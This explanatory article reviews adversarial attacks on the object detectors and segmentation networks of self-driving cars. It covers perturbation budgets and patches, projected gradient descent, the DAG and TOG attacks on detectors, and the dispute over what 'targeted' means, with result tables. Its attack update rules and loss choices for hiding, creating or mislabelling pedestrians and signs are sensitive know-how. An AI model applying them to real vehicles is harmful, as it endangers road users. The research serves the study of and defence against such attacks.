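# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on camera-based object detection and semantic segmentation in self-driving cars

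## What does a self-driving car's camera software output, and what is an adversarial attack on it?

An adversarial attack on a camera-based driving system is a change to what the camera captures, designed to cause errors in the system's vision model. The attacker accepts any error in an untargeted attack but seeks a specific one in a targeted attack, such as an undetected pedestrian or a stop sign that the model classifies as another sign.

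The vision model is a neural network, a function with millions of numerical weights learned in training, and in a car it usually does several tasks at once. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (Ravi Kumar, 2021) describes a single network for the cameras that cover the nearest ten metres around the vehicle. It performs six tasks in real time, including object detection, semantic segmentation and distance estimation. Object detection outputs a list of boxes around things such as cars, people and signs. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road or person.

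### From candidates to a list of boxes

A detector's final output is a short list. Each entry holds a rectangle (four numbers), a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network itself produces a much longer output, which a clean-up stage cuts down.

The YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") is a convenient example because Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who develop it, call it the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. The first version, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) presented in *You Only Look Once*, divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell predicts two boxes, for 98 in all. Each box has a confidence that combines the probability that it contains any object with how well it fits that object. Each cell also predicts a probability for each class, assuming an object is present. Multiplying a box's confidence by its cell's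 probability for a class gives the box's score for that class, so a confidence of 0.8 and a pedestrian probability of 0.9 give a pedestrian score of 0.72.

*YOLOv3* (2018) gave each candidate box an objectness score, a separate number for whether the box holds any object. The detector uses three grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells, according to *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacking the clean-up stage. With three boxes per cell, that makes 10,647 candidates per image, and the software discards those whose objectness falls below a preset threshold. Newer versions have no separate objectness score. *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) reports that YOLOv8 had already dropped it, and the dense output of YOLO26 consists of 8,400 candidates, each with four box numbers and one score per class.

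Many of these candidates cover the same object, so the clean-up step has to measure how much they overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. For example, suppose one box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a second box of the same size is shifted 20 pixels to the right. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

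*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes the usual procedure for filtering candidate boxes. The software first deletes every candidate that scores below a confidence threshold. It then runs non-maximum suppression (NMS), which moves the highest-scoring box to the final list, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a second threshold, and repeats until no candidates are left. Suppose three candidates on one pedestrian score 0.72, 0.65 and 0.10, the confidence threshold is 0.25 and the NMS threshold is 0.5. The confidence threshold removes the third candidate. NMS then keeps the first and deletes the second as a duplicate, because their IoU is 0.67. If a pedestrian's best candidate drops from 0.26 to 0.24, the pedestrian disappears from the final list, which keeps no record of candidates that narrowly missed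 the threshold.

Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN instead propose regions first, then classify and refine each one. Transformer-based detectors in the DETR family predict a fixed-size set of boxes directly and need no NMS. YOLO26 can produce either a dense output that needs NMS or, by default, at most 300 detections without it. However, Jocher and colleagues write that most detectors built on convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image) rely on NMS.

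Evaluators score a detector by comparing its list of detections with boxes that people drew. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If the images contain ten pedestrians and the detector reports eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6.

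Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, since a lower threshold lets through more boxes, both right and wrong. Average precision (AP) removes this dependence. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. If an image contains two pedestrians and the three detections, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 2/3 from there to full recall, which gives an AP of about 0.83.

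Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, so APs of 0.83 for pedestrians and 0.91 for cars give an mAP of 0.87. Benchmarks compute it differently. PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes, samples the precision-recall curve at 11 levels of recall. COCO, with 80 classes, samples it at 101 levels and also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises loosely fitting boxes. Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, and the first YOLO's 63.4% on VOC does not make it a better detector than the YOLO26 models, which score 40.9% to 57.5% on COCO.

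### A label for every pixel

A segmentation model returns a label map the same size as the image. The usual example in driving research is Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) still evaluates on it. Each image has 2,097,152 pixels (2048 by 1024). The model scores 19 classes for each pixel and assigns the label with the highest score. It applies no confidence threshold and does not list separate objects, so two pedestrians who overlap in the image form one connected region of "person" pixels.

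People drew the reference maps, spending more than an hour and a half per image on the 5,000 finely annotated ones. They used 30 classes, but the benchmark leaves out the rarest. They labelled unclear regions "void", and these regions do not count towards the score. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, so the reference maps are slightly uncertain.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that a model labels correctly. A model can score high by labeling large surfaces correctly, even if it misses smaller objects. For example, if 950 of 1,000 pixels show road and 50 show a person, a model that labels every pixel as road has a pixel accuracy of 95%.

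IoU for a class is calculated as it is for boxes, but with pixel counts instead of areas. It is the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to the class, divided by the total of those pixels, the pixels it wrongly assigned to the class, and the pixels of that class it missed. In the example, road has an IoU of 950/1,000 = 0.95 and person has an IoU of 0. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the unweighted average over classes, here 0.475, so missing the person lowers the score noticeably.

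Errors on distant pedestrians are harder to see in a score for a whole dataset. Evaluators add up the pixel counts of all images before they divide, as *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) specifies for its own scores, so a pedestrian close to the camera outweighs several distant ones. Cordts and colleagues measured this problem by shrinking the true label maps by a factor of 32, enlarging them again and scoring the result as if a model had predicted it. These blocky maps reached an mIoU of 75.4%, above the 67.1% of the best model at the time. The same maps scored 53.7% on a variant of the metric that covers only road users and counts small ones as much as large ones. A model can therefore reach a respectable mIoU while poorly labeling the small, distant people a car should notice.

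### What the attacker may change and know

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) defines an adversarial example as a clean image that someone has intentionally perturbed to fool a model. If x is the clean image and δ the perturbation, the adversarial example is x' = x + δ.

Without a limit on δ, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could paint the image black. This limit is called the perturbation budget. A common type, the L-infinity budget, caps the change to any single pixel value. Digital images store the brightness of each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Such a change is hard to see, but the attacker can change all 6.3 million values in a Cityscapes image at once. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo,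 Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a budget of 4/255, in which an image classifier recognises a robin with 98.23% confidence before the attack and gives a wrong class after it.

A patch is a visible, usually printable pattern in one region of the scene. The attack budget limits the patch's area instead of the strength of the change. The attacker may use any colours a printer can produce inside the patch but changes nothing outside it. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers about 0.5% of a Cityscapes image. To add faint noise to the whole image, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the model, whereas a patch can simply be stuck to a surface. Unlike digital noise, the patch has to remain effective after printing and under changing light and viewing angles.

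Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel value. With black-box access, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. Guo and colleagues also list a grey-box case in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

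A black-box attacker can send the model many images and learn from its outputs, or can compute an attack on a substitute model and use it on the real one. The second method, called transfer, can work because different networks tend to share weaknesses. Akhtar and Mian report that in the first experiments on the subject, perturbations made for one network also fooled others. But attacks usually become weaker when transferred. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of small photographs to withstand attacks. Its accuracy was 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred ones.

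### One step of projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks in this field build on projected gradient descent (PGD). It reuses the machinery of training. Training computes a loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is far from the right one, and adjusts the weights to make it smaller. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. Mądry and colleagues give the step, here in slightly simplified notation:

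```
x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign( ∇x L(x_old, y) ) )
```

L is the loss, y the true label, ∇x the gradient with respect to the image, α the step size and Π the projection. In order:

1. The attacker runs the model on the current image and computes the loss.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value and keeps only its sign, plus or minus.
3. Every pixel value moves by α in the direction of its sign.
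4. The projection pulls back any value that has left the budget around the original image. Implementations also keep values between 0 and 255.

For example, a pixel value might start at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If its gradient is 0.003, the sign is positive and the first step raises the value to 122. A gradient of 3 would raise it by the same amount, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128.

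The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, is PGD with a single step as large as the whole budget. PGD usually takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and often starts from a random point within the budget. For each of five example images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses were close together. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so it does not establish the same for detectors or segmentation models.

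### Untargeted and targeted attacks on a classifier

An untargeted attack on an image classifier f, which returns one label per image, succeeds if f(x') ≠ y, where x' is the altered image and y is its true label. A targeted attack succeeds if f(x') = t, where t is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Every successful targeted attack therefore also meets the untargeted definition, but an untargeted attack can succeed without producing t.

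In PGD the two goals differ by a label and a sign:

```
untargeted:  x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign( ∇x L(x_old, y) ) )
targeted:    x_new = Π( x_old − α · sign( ∇x L(x_old, t) ) )
```

The untargeted step raises the loss on the true label, while the minus sign in the targeted step makes it lower the loss on the chosen label, t. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a label, so lowering the loss on t is the same as raising the probability of t.

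A sign classifier might give a stop sign probabilities of 0.70 for "stop", 0.20 for "speed limit" and 0.10 for "yield". The loss is then 0.36 on "stop" and 1.61 on "speed limit". Suppose an attack changes the probabilities to 0.30 for "stop", 0.25 for "speed limit" and 0.45 for "yield". The loss on "stop" rises to 1.20 and the classifier outputs "yield", which is a success for an untargeted attack. A targeted attack aimed at "speed limit" would have failed with this result, even though the loss on that label fell to 1.39.

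Attackers also have to choose the target class t, and the choice affects how significant a successful attack is. Akhtar and Mian describe an early method that always chose the class with the lowest predicted probability, because a random target can be similar to the correct class, such as another breed of dog. The meaning of hitting t is clear when the model outputs one label per image, but not when it outputs a list of boxes or a map of two million labels.

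## What counts as targeted when the output is many boxes or a whole label map?

After an attack, a detector's list can be wrong in one entry and right in all the others, unlike a classifier's single label, which is either right or wrong.

Suppose a camera image shows a stop sign, a pedestrian and two cars, and the detector finds all four, each with the right class and a well-fitting box. Five attacks on this image might lead to five different outputs:

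- Output A lists the stop sign and both cars as before, but not the pedestrian.
- Output B has the same four boxes, but the class of the stop sign is now "speed limit".
- Output C has all four objects, all correct, plus a pedestrian where the road is empty.
- Output D is an empty list.
- Output E lists the stop sign and both cars as before, but only two partial "pedestrian" boxes cover the pedestrian, each with an IoU of 0.4 with the true box.

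All five contain an error, but an attacker who wanted one of them would usually have no use for the others.

### How much has to be wrong

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attack with the condition used for classifiers, f(x') ≠ y, where y now holds the box and class of every object. Read literally, this condition counts an attack as successful if a single box is one pixel too wide. Even the clean image would meet it, since a detector's boxes almost never match hand-drawn ones exactly. Label maps have the same problem, since even two human annotators disagree on some pixels.

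*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares the attacked output with the detector's output on the clean image, so errors the detector was already making do not count as successes for the attacker. The test still needs some tolerance for small shifts, such as an IoU threshold.

Researchers also disagree about how much damage an untargeted attack has to do, and some accept a single error. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack on the traffic-light software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which counted as successful if the software missed the light, misplaced the box or got the colour wrong. All five outputs above would count as successes by this kind of test.

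*The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019), an attack taxonomy by researchers at the company neurocat and at Volkswagen, uses a stricter definition, in which an untargeted attacker wants as many misclassifications as possible. Of the five outputs, only D gets every object wrong.

A third option is to measure average accuracy over a whole dataset. Chow and colleagues report that their untargeted attack cut the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector from 83.43% to 0.56% on the PASCAL VOC test images. The detector got almost nothing right, but the mAP does not show whether objects vanished, changed class or appeared from nowhere. When they attacked four example images with the same method, Faster R-CNN reported false objects in three and nothing in the fourth, which showed two cats. Average accuracy is also a poor test for a narrow attack, because hiding one pedestrian in a thousand images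 barely changes the mAP.

### How much the attacker chooses

Goals differ in how much of the output they fix. An untargeted attack fixes nothing beyond the presence of an error.

Hiding a chosen object constrains the detector's output a little more. In *SSMI* (2022), the attacker picks one or more objects in an image and wants the detector to stop identifying them. If that is the only goal, outputs A and D are equally good for an attacker who picked the pedestrian.

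A mislabelling attack succeeds only if the detector still places a box on the object. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) distinguishes attacks that aim for any wrong class from attacks that aim for a particular one. Pavlitska and colleagues attempted the second kind, using patches designed to make a detector report a red traffic light as green in the same place.

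Unlike a classifier, a detector can report two classes for one object, which makes it harder to define when a targeted attack has succeeded. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) printed stop signs altered to make Faster R-CNN report a person or a sports ball. The detector could report a stop sign and a person at the same spot, so they counted a success only if the chosen class had the highest confidence of all the classes detected.

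A creation attack can target a class, a location or both. *ODPure* (2026) describes attacks that produce a false detection in a specified region. In *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022), the attacker chooses a class and aims to make the detector report it in any image, including images with no objects.

Some goals apply to a class throughout the image, such as hiding every pedestrian. The broadest goals specify the entire output. For a detector, this could be an empty list, as in D. For a segmentation model, it is a chosen label for each of two million pixels.

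### The preservation requirement

An attacker who hides the pedestrian may also want the rest of the output to stay the same, a condition called the preservation requirement. It rules out D and makes A the right result. It also means the goal specifies every entry in the output, even though the attacker wants to change only one.

The target output is the set of boxes or the label map that the attacker wants the model to produce. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) creates it by editing the list of correct detections. The attacker deletes an object's entry to hide it, or changes the class and keeps the box to mislabel it. The rest of the list stays the same, so the target output also specifies that the other detections should not change.

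An attacker may want to preserve the rest of the output to avoid notice. A missing pedestrian among correctly detected cars is harder to recognise as a fault than a detector that suddenly reports nothing on a busy street. Assion and colleagues list avoiding notice as a separate aim, in which the wrong output still shows a plausible traffic situation.

Leaving other predictions unchanged can conflict with the rest of the attack. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this conflict in its simplest form, with classifiers. They looked for a single perturbation that an attacker could add to every image. It had to make the classifier mistake one class for another, for example "turn right ahead" for "turn left ahead", without changing its predictions for images of other classes. When they trained the perturbation only to cause that mistake,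 it also pushed many images of other classes into the chosen class. They therefore added a loss term that penalises changes to the predictions for those images.

With both terms and a budget of 15/255, the results depended on the dataset. On German traffic signs, averaged over ten pairs of classes, the perturbation moved 86.7% of the attacked class's images and 1.2% of the other images into the chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it moved 78.6% of the attacked class's images and 18.8% of the others for the same type of network. The figures for other images exclude those moved into a different wrong class, such as a "no passing" sign classified as "slippery road" when the chosen class was "turn left ahead", so 1.2% may understate the side effects.

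### Goals for a label map

Assion and colleagues sort the attacker's goals into four types. They had driving in mind, and the types fit segmentation especially well:

- Untargeted: as many pixels as possible get a wrong label, and the attacker does not care which.
- Static target: the model returns one fixed label map whatever the camera sees, such as an empty street.
- Dynamic target: the label map stays as it was, except that a chosen class disappears. An example is removing pedestrians from every traffic scene.
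- Confusing target: the label map stays as it was, except that objects of a chosen class move or change size. If pedestrians shrink, they seem to be further away.

Dynamic and confusing targets include the preservation requirement, but static targets do not. An attacker who used a static target on a moving car would make the model predict the same street scene in every frame, even after the car had turned a corner.

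The static and dynamic types come from earlier work by Metzen and colleagues. Assion and colleagues illustrate a confusing target by enlarging the pedestrians in the output of ICNet, a fast segmentation network. They report this for one sample image and give no success rate, so it shows that the goal is possible but not how often an attacker could reach it.

Hiding an object in a label map, unlike hiding it from a detector, always means getting its pixels mislabelled, because every pixel needs a label. An attacker who hides a pedestrian must either choose a replacement class, such as road or pavement, or accept any class other than "person".

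### The dispute over the word "targeted"

Authors agree that the main kinds of error are missing objects, false objects and wrong classes, but they disagree about which count as targeted.

Chow and colleagues call hiding, creation and mislabelling attacks targeted, as long as the attacker aims for that kind of error. They reserve "untargeted" for attacks where the attacker accepts an "incorrect result of any form". Pavlitska and colleagues list the same three kinds, citing an earlier paper from Chow's group, but call only mislabelling targeted and the other two untargeted.

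The second usage makes sense if a target has to be a class. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) defines a targeted attack by the chosen class alone to stay consistent with classification, though it acknowledges that detectors also output boxes and confidence scores. Nguyen and colleagues also start from the class, but they count hiding as targeted because its target is the "background" class or the absence of a detection.

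Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, draw the line differently again. DETOUR is a backdoor attack, which means that the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector later errs whenever a certain trigger, in this case a mug, is in view. This differs from changing the image of an untouched model, but the definitions apply to both. Each of the three kinds of error can be targeted or untargeted:

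| | Hiding | Creation | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | targeted | targeted | targeted |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | untargeted | untargeted | targeted |
| Liu and colleagues | targeted if one class disappears and the rest stays; untargeted if everything disappears | targeted if the attacker chooses the class; untargeted if classes are random | targeted if objects take one chosen class; untargeted if every class changes to the next one on the list |

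An attack meant to produce the empty list, D, is therefore targeted according to Chow and colleagues but untargeted according to the other two groups. Liu and colleagues agree with Chow and colleagues that A is targeted, because only the pedestrian class disappears.

The attack in the last cell of the table requires every object of class 7 to become class 8, and every object of class 8 to become class 9. Most authors would call that targeted, because the attacker has chosen a wrong label for each object in advance. However, when Liu and colleagues measure this attack, they count any wrong class as a success, which fits the name "untargeted" better than the way they train the attack.

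Part of the confusion over "targeted" predates the research on detectors. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, points out that the word referred to a particular input in an earlier taxonomy by Barreno, while later authors use it for a particular output class. In areas such as intrusion detection, an attack that fits one meaning usually fits the other. There are usually only two possible outputs, so an attacker who picks the input has also picked the wrong output. Hiding a chosen pedestrian is similar, because the attacker picks the object and wants the detector not to report it.

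From here on, an attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the output is wrong in the way the attacker chose, and untargeted if any error counts as success. Hiding and creation attacks are therefore targeted when only a missing or invented object counts as success, even if no class is involved. As with classifiers, every success of a targeted attack would also be a success for an untargeted one.

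This definition also fits attackers' goals. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on driving systems, lists goals such as causing a collision, making the car break a traffic rule or leaving it stuck on the road. Hiding a vehicle ahead could achieve the first, making a red light read as green the second, and creating a false obstacle the third. A definition based on class alone would group the hidden vehicle and the false obstacle with random errors.

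A drawback of this usage is that "targeted" covers goals that fix very different amounts of the output. An attack that accepts any wrong class for one chosen stop sign is a borderline case, because it fixes the object but not the class. The word is therefore informative only when the goal is also stated, including whether the preservation requirement applies.

### The goal and the loss

In *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, targeted attacks on detectors lower a loss and untargeted attacks raise one, the same rule that PGD applies to classifiers.

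For detectors, the rule has exceptions in both directions. DAG, an attack on two-stage detectors that Chow and colleagues classify as untargeted, gives each proposed region a random wrong label and pushes the model towards it. If the random label for a pedestrian is "bus" and the detector reports a dog, the attack has still succeeded, because the attacker wanted any error. Conversely, Chow and colleagues make a detector report false objects by raising the loss on an empty list of objects, and they call this attack targeted.

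The same loss can also serve several goals. Assion and colleagues use the average cross-entropy between the model's prediction and a target label map for static, dynamic and confusing targets, and change only the target map. They treat the loss as a measure of how close the attacker has come to the goal, and a different measure could replace it without changing the goal.

An attack's success test is a better guide than its loss to whether the attack is targeted. If the test accepts any error, the attack is untargeted, even if the method optimized for a specific label for every object.

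### Which goals the five outputs meet

The table shows several goals applied to the scene with the stop sign, the pedestrian and the two cars. "Rest preserved" means the preservation requirement applies.

| Goal | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Every real object missed or mislabelled | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Pedestrian hidden | yes | no | no | yes | depends |
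| Pedestrian hidden, rest preserved | yes | no | no | no | depends |
| Stop sign labelled "speed limit", rest preserved | no | yes | no | no | no |
| False pedestrian added, rest preserved | no | no | yes | no | depends |
| Empty list | no | no | no | yes | no |

In C, the attacker succeeds while the detector still finds every real object. A test that only checks whether the detector found the stop sign, the pedestrian and the cars would miss the attack, although the self-driving car may brake for someone who is not there.

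B shows why mislabelling needs its own category. The output no longer contains a stop sign, which may be all the attacker wanted, but the detector still puts a box in the right place, so it has not missed the object.

E depends on how strictly the evaluator matches boxes to objects. Suppose the pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the two partial boxes cover its top 80 rows and bottom 80 rows. Each covers 8,000 of the 20,000 pixels, for an IoU of 0.4, and together they cover 80% of the true box. Non-maximum suppression keeps both because they do not overlap.

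With the common threshold of 0.5, neither box matches the pedestrian, so the attacker has hidden them. A strict evaluator might still say the attack violated the preservation requirement, because the output now contains two boxes that match no object. With a threshold of 0.3, one box matches the pedestrian and the other is surplus, so the same output contains a false pedestrian but no missing one. Nguyen and colleagues list shrunken boxes under hiding and redundant boxes under creation, so their categories allow both readings.

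## How are attacks on object detectors built for each goal?

A classifier has one answer to get wrong, so an attacker needs only one loss. Detectors such as YOLOv3 learn from a loss with three parts, and an attacker can use any of them, alone or together:

```
L = L_obj + L_box + L_class
```

In the detector's loss, L_obj covers objectness, L_box covers the position and size of the box, and L_class covers the class of the object in it. The attacker's goal determines which part of the loss to use, which list of objects to present as correct, and whether to raise or lower the loss.

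Suppose the best candidate on a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.8. Measured against the correct list of objects, which contains the pedestrian, its objectness loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. An attacker can instead measure the loss against an empty list, which gives −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61. To hide the pedestrian, the attacker lowers this second loss, which pushes the objectness towards 0. To create objects, the attacker can flip the sign and raise the same loss, which pushes objectness towards 1, even for candidates on bare road, until the detector reports objects that do not exist.

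### DAG: a wrong label for every proposal

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, built DAG, short for Dense Adversary Generation, from class scores alone. It attacks the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes, known as proposals, in five steps:

1. The attacker collects the proposals for the clean image and keeps those that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its class a confidence above 0.1.
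2. The attacker shuffles the list of classes at random, once per image, and so gives each proposal a wrong label. Every "person" proposal might get "bus" and every "car" proposal "dog".
3. For each proposal that the detector still classifies correctly, the attacker computes the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, and adds these gradients together.
4. The attacker scales the sum so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and adds it to the image.
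5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the detector misclassifies every proposal, or for at most 150 rounds.

For example, a proposal on a pedestrian might start with scores of 5.0 for "person", 2.0 for "car" and 1.0 for "bus", where "bus" is the assigned label. After some rounds, the scores might be 3.0, 3.1 and 2.5. The proposal now counts as a car, so DAG drops it from the sum, even though "bus" never had the highest score. DAG's stopping rule is therefore untargeted, because it only checks that the correct class no longer has the highest score.

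The main difficulty is that the proposals depend on the image. After the attacker changes the pixels, the first stage may propose new regions, which the second stage may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues addressed this by attacking many more proposals. Faster R-CNN runs non-maximum suppression on its proposals, normally with an IoU threshold of 0.70, which leaves about 300 per image. They raised the threshold to 0.90, which removes only near-duplicates and leaves about 3,000. Almost any box the detector might propose later is then within a few pixels of one already attacked. In their tests, the mAP after the attack fell as the threshold rose.

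On the PASCAL VOC test images, DAG reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN model (FR-VGG-07) from 69.14% to 5.92% after an average of about 41 rounds. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image, the mAP fell only to 68.68%, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise and not the amount.

Two other untargeted attacks from the same period, RAP and UEA, also depend on the proposal stage. RAP lowers the objectness of the proposals and shifts their boxes far out of place. UEA trains a separate network to generate the perturbation in one pass, with a loss that disturbs the features the detector extracts from the image. DAG, RAP and UEA cannot directly attack a one-stage detector such as YOLO, which has no proposals.

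### TOG: one update rule per goal

Chow and colleagues removed this dependence with a family of attacks called TOG, short for targeted objectness gradient. TOG is PGD applied to the detector's own training loss. In the rules below, O is the correct list of objects, ∅ the empty list and O* the target output:

```
untargeted:    x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign( ∇x L(x_old, O) ) )
hiding:        x_new = Π( x_old − α · sign( ∇x L_obj(x_old, ∅) ) )
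creation:      x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign( ∇x L_obj(x_old, ∅) ) )
mislabelling:  x_new = Π( x_old − α · sign( ∇x L(x_old, O*) ) )
```

The untargeted rule increases all three parts of the loss, measured against the correct list of objects. The hiding rule uses only the objectness part and measures it against an empty list, so it erases every object in the image. Hiding a single pedestrian requires a target list that still includes every other object. The creation rule is just as unselective, because the attacker chooses neither the class nor the location of the false objects.

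Of the four rules, only the mislabelling rule has a loss that also encourages the attack to preserve part of the detector's original output, since the loss rises if a box moves or vanishes. Chow and colleagues show two images in which the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella but still finds the person in one and the car in the other.

All four rules used ten steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (8/255). Mislabelling was tried with two target classes for each object: the wrong classes in which the detector had the most and the least confidence on the clean image. The table gives the resulting mAP in per cent. SSD512 is another one-stage detector.

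| Goal | YOLOv3, VOC | SSD512, VOC | Faster R-CNN, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 79.83 | 67.37 | 54.16 |
| Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.74 | 2.64 | 3.52 |
| Hiding | 0.32 | 6.23 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Creation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| Mislabelling, most likely wrong class | 3.15 | 2.53 | 2.14 | 5.43 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 0.76 |

On YOLOv3, each attack took between 0.77 and 1.02 seconds per image, including the detection itself. That is fast enough for experiments on stored images but far too slow for a live camera. For hiding and creation, Chow and colleagues also trained perturbations in advance that work on any image, which avoids this delay.

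Both false detections and missed objects can push average precision (AP) close to zero, so the scores near zero do not show that the detectors failed in the way the attacker chose. This is clearest for creation attacks, which add false objects. Suppose a detector finds both pedestrians in an image but ranks 98 false pedestrians above them. Precision never exceeds 2/100, so the AP for pedestrians is about 0.02, even though the detector missed nobody. An attack that hid both pedestrians would give almost the same score, an AP of 0.

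The number of detected boxes gives better evidence that the goals differ. At every confidence threshold that Chow and colleagues tried, hiding attacks sharply reduced the number of detections, creation attacks sharply increased it, and mislabelling attacks left it almost unchanged. Mislabelling produced the chosen class less reliably than its low mAP suggests. When the target was the least likely class, nearly all objects received a wrong class, but fewer than 80% received the chosen one.

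Chow and colleagues also compared TOG's untargeted rule with the three older attacks on the same Faster R-CNN, which scored 67.37% without an attack:

| Attack | What it disturbs | mAP after attack (%) | Seconds per image | Largest change to a pixel value (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | all three parts of the loss | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8 |
| DAG | class scores of proposals | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6 |
| RAP | objectness and position of proposals | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21 |
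| UEA | image features and class scores | 18.07 | 0.17 | 87 |

TOG leaves the detector with the lowest mAP, but DAG comes within one point of it with smaller changes to the image. DAG also alters only about half of the pixels, while TOG alters nearly all of them. UEA did worst, partly because it generates images of 300 by 300 pixels, which had to be enlarged for this detector. TOG's main advantage is that the same method works on one-stage and two-stage detectors and for every goal.

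### How much objectness matters

TOG's untargeted rule raises all three parts of the loss at once, which leaves open how much each contributes. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, separated them. They attacked YOLOv4 on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes in which they distinguished cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and on a subset of COCO with eight traffic classes, including traffic lights and stop signs. All their attacks were untargeted and raised one part of the loss, or the sum of all three. With ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255, the mAP in per cent was:

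| Part of the loss attacked | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.10 | 66.10 |
| Box position | 69.44 | 62.86 |
| Class | 70.51 | 62.52 |
| Objectness | 24.27 | 19.02 |
| All three | 24.62 | 19.22 |

Attacking objectness causes nearly all the damage. Attacking it alone works slightly better than attacking all three parts, by less than half a point. The result also holds at a small budget of 2/255, where the objectness attack lowered the KITTI score to 37.46%, compared with 79.23% for the class attack.

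Choi and Tian suggest that class and position both depend heavily on objectness, so an error in objectness also corrupts the other two. In their example images, the objectness attack mostly produced false boxes. This fits the loss, because most candidates in a street scene cover no object, and raising the loss on those candidates raises their objectness. An untargeted attack can therefore become a creation attack even if the attacker did not intend it.

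The weak result for box position is partly due to the scoring. Choi and Tian counted a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5, and a box 100 pixels wide has to shift more than 33 pixels sideways to fall below that threshold. An attack could shift every box of that width by 20 pixels, enough to misplace a pedestrian at the kerb, without lowering the mAP.

Attacking class scores alone worked poorly on YOLOv4, but DAG caused Faster R-CNN to fail that way. The difference is partly because Faster R-CNN has "background" among its classes, so its class scores also determine whether there is an object at all. YOLOv4 uses a separate objectness score for that. DAG also ran for up to 150 rounds instead of ten, so the two results are not directly comparable.

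Choi and Tian then tried to fix the weakness with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. They made the attacked images with a single FGSM step and tested the models against ten-step objectness attacks, both with a budget of 4/255. On KITTI, the attack lowered the ordinary model's score by nearly 52 points, to 28.43%. Training on objectness attacks raised the score under attack to 49.43%, while training on attacks against box position raised it only to 37.86%.

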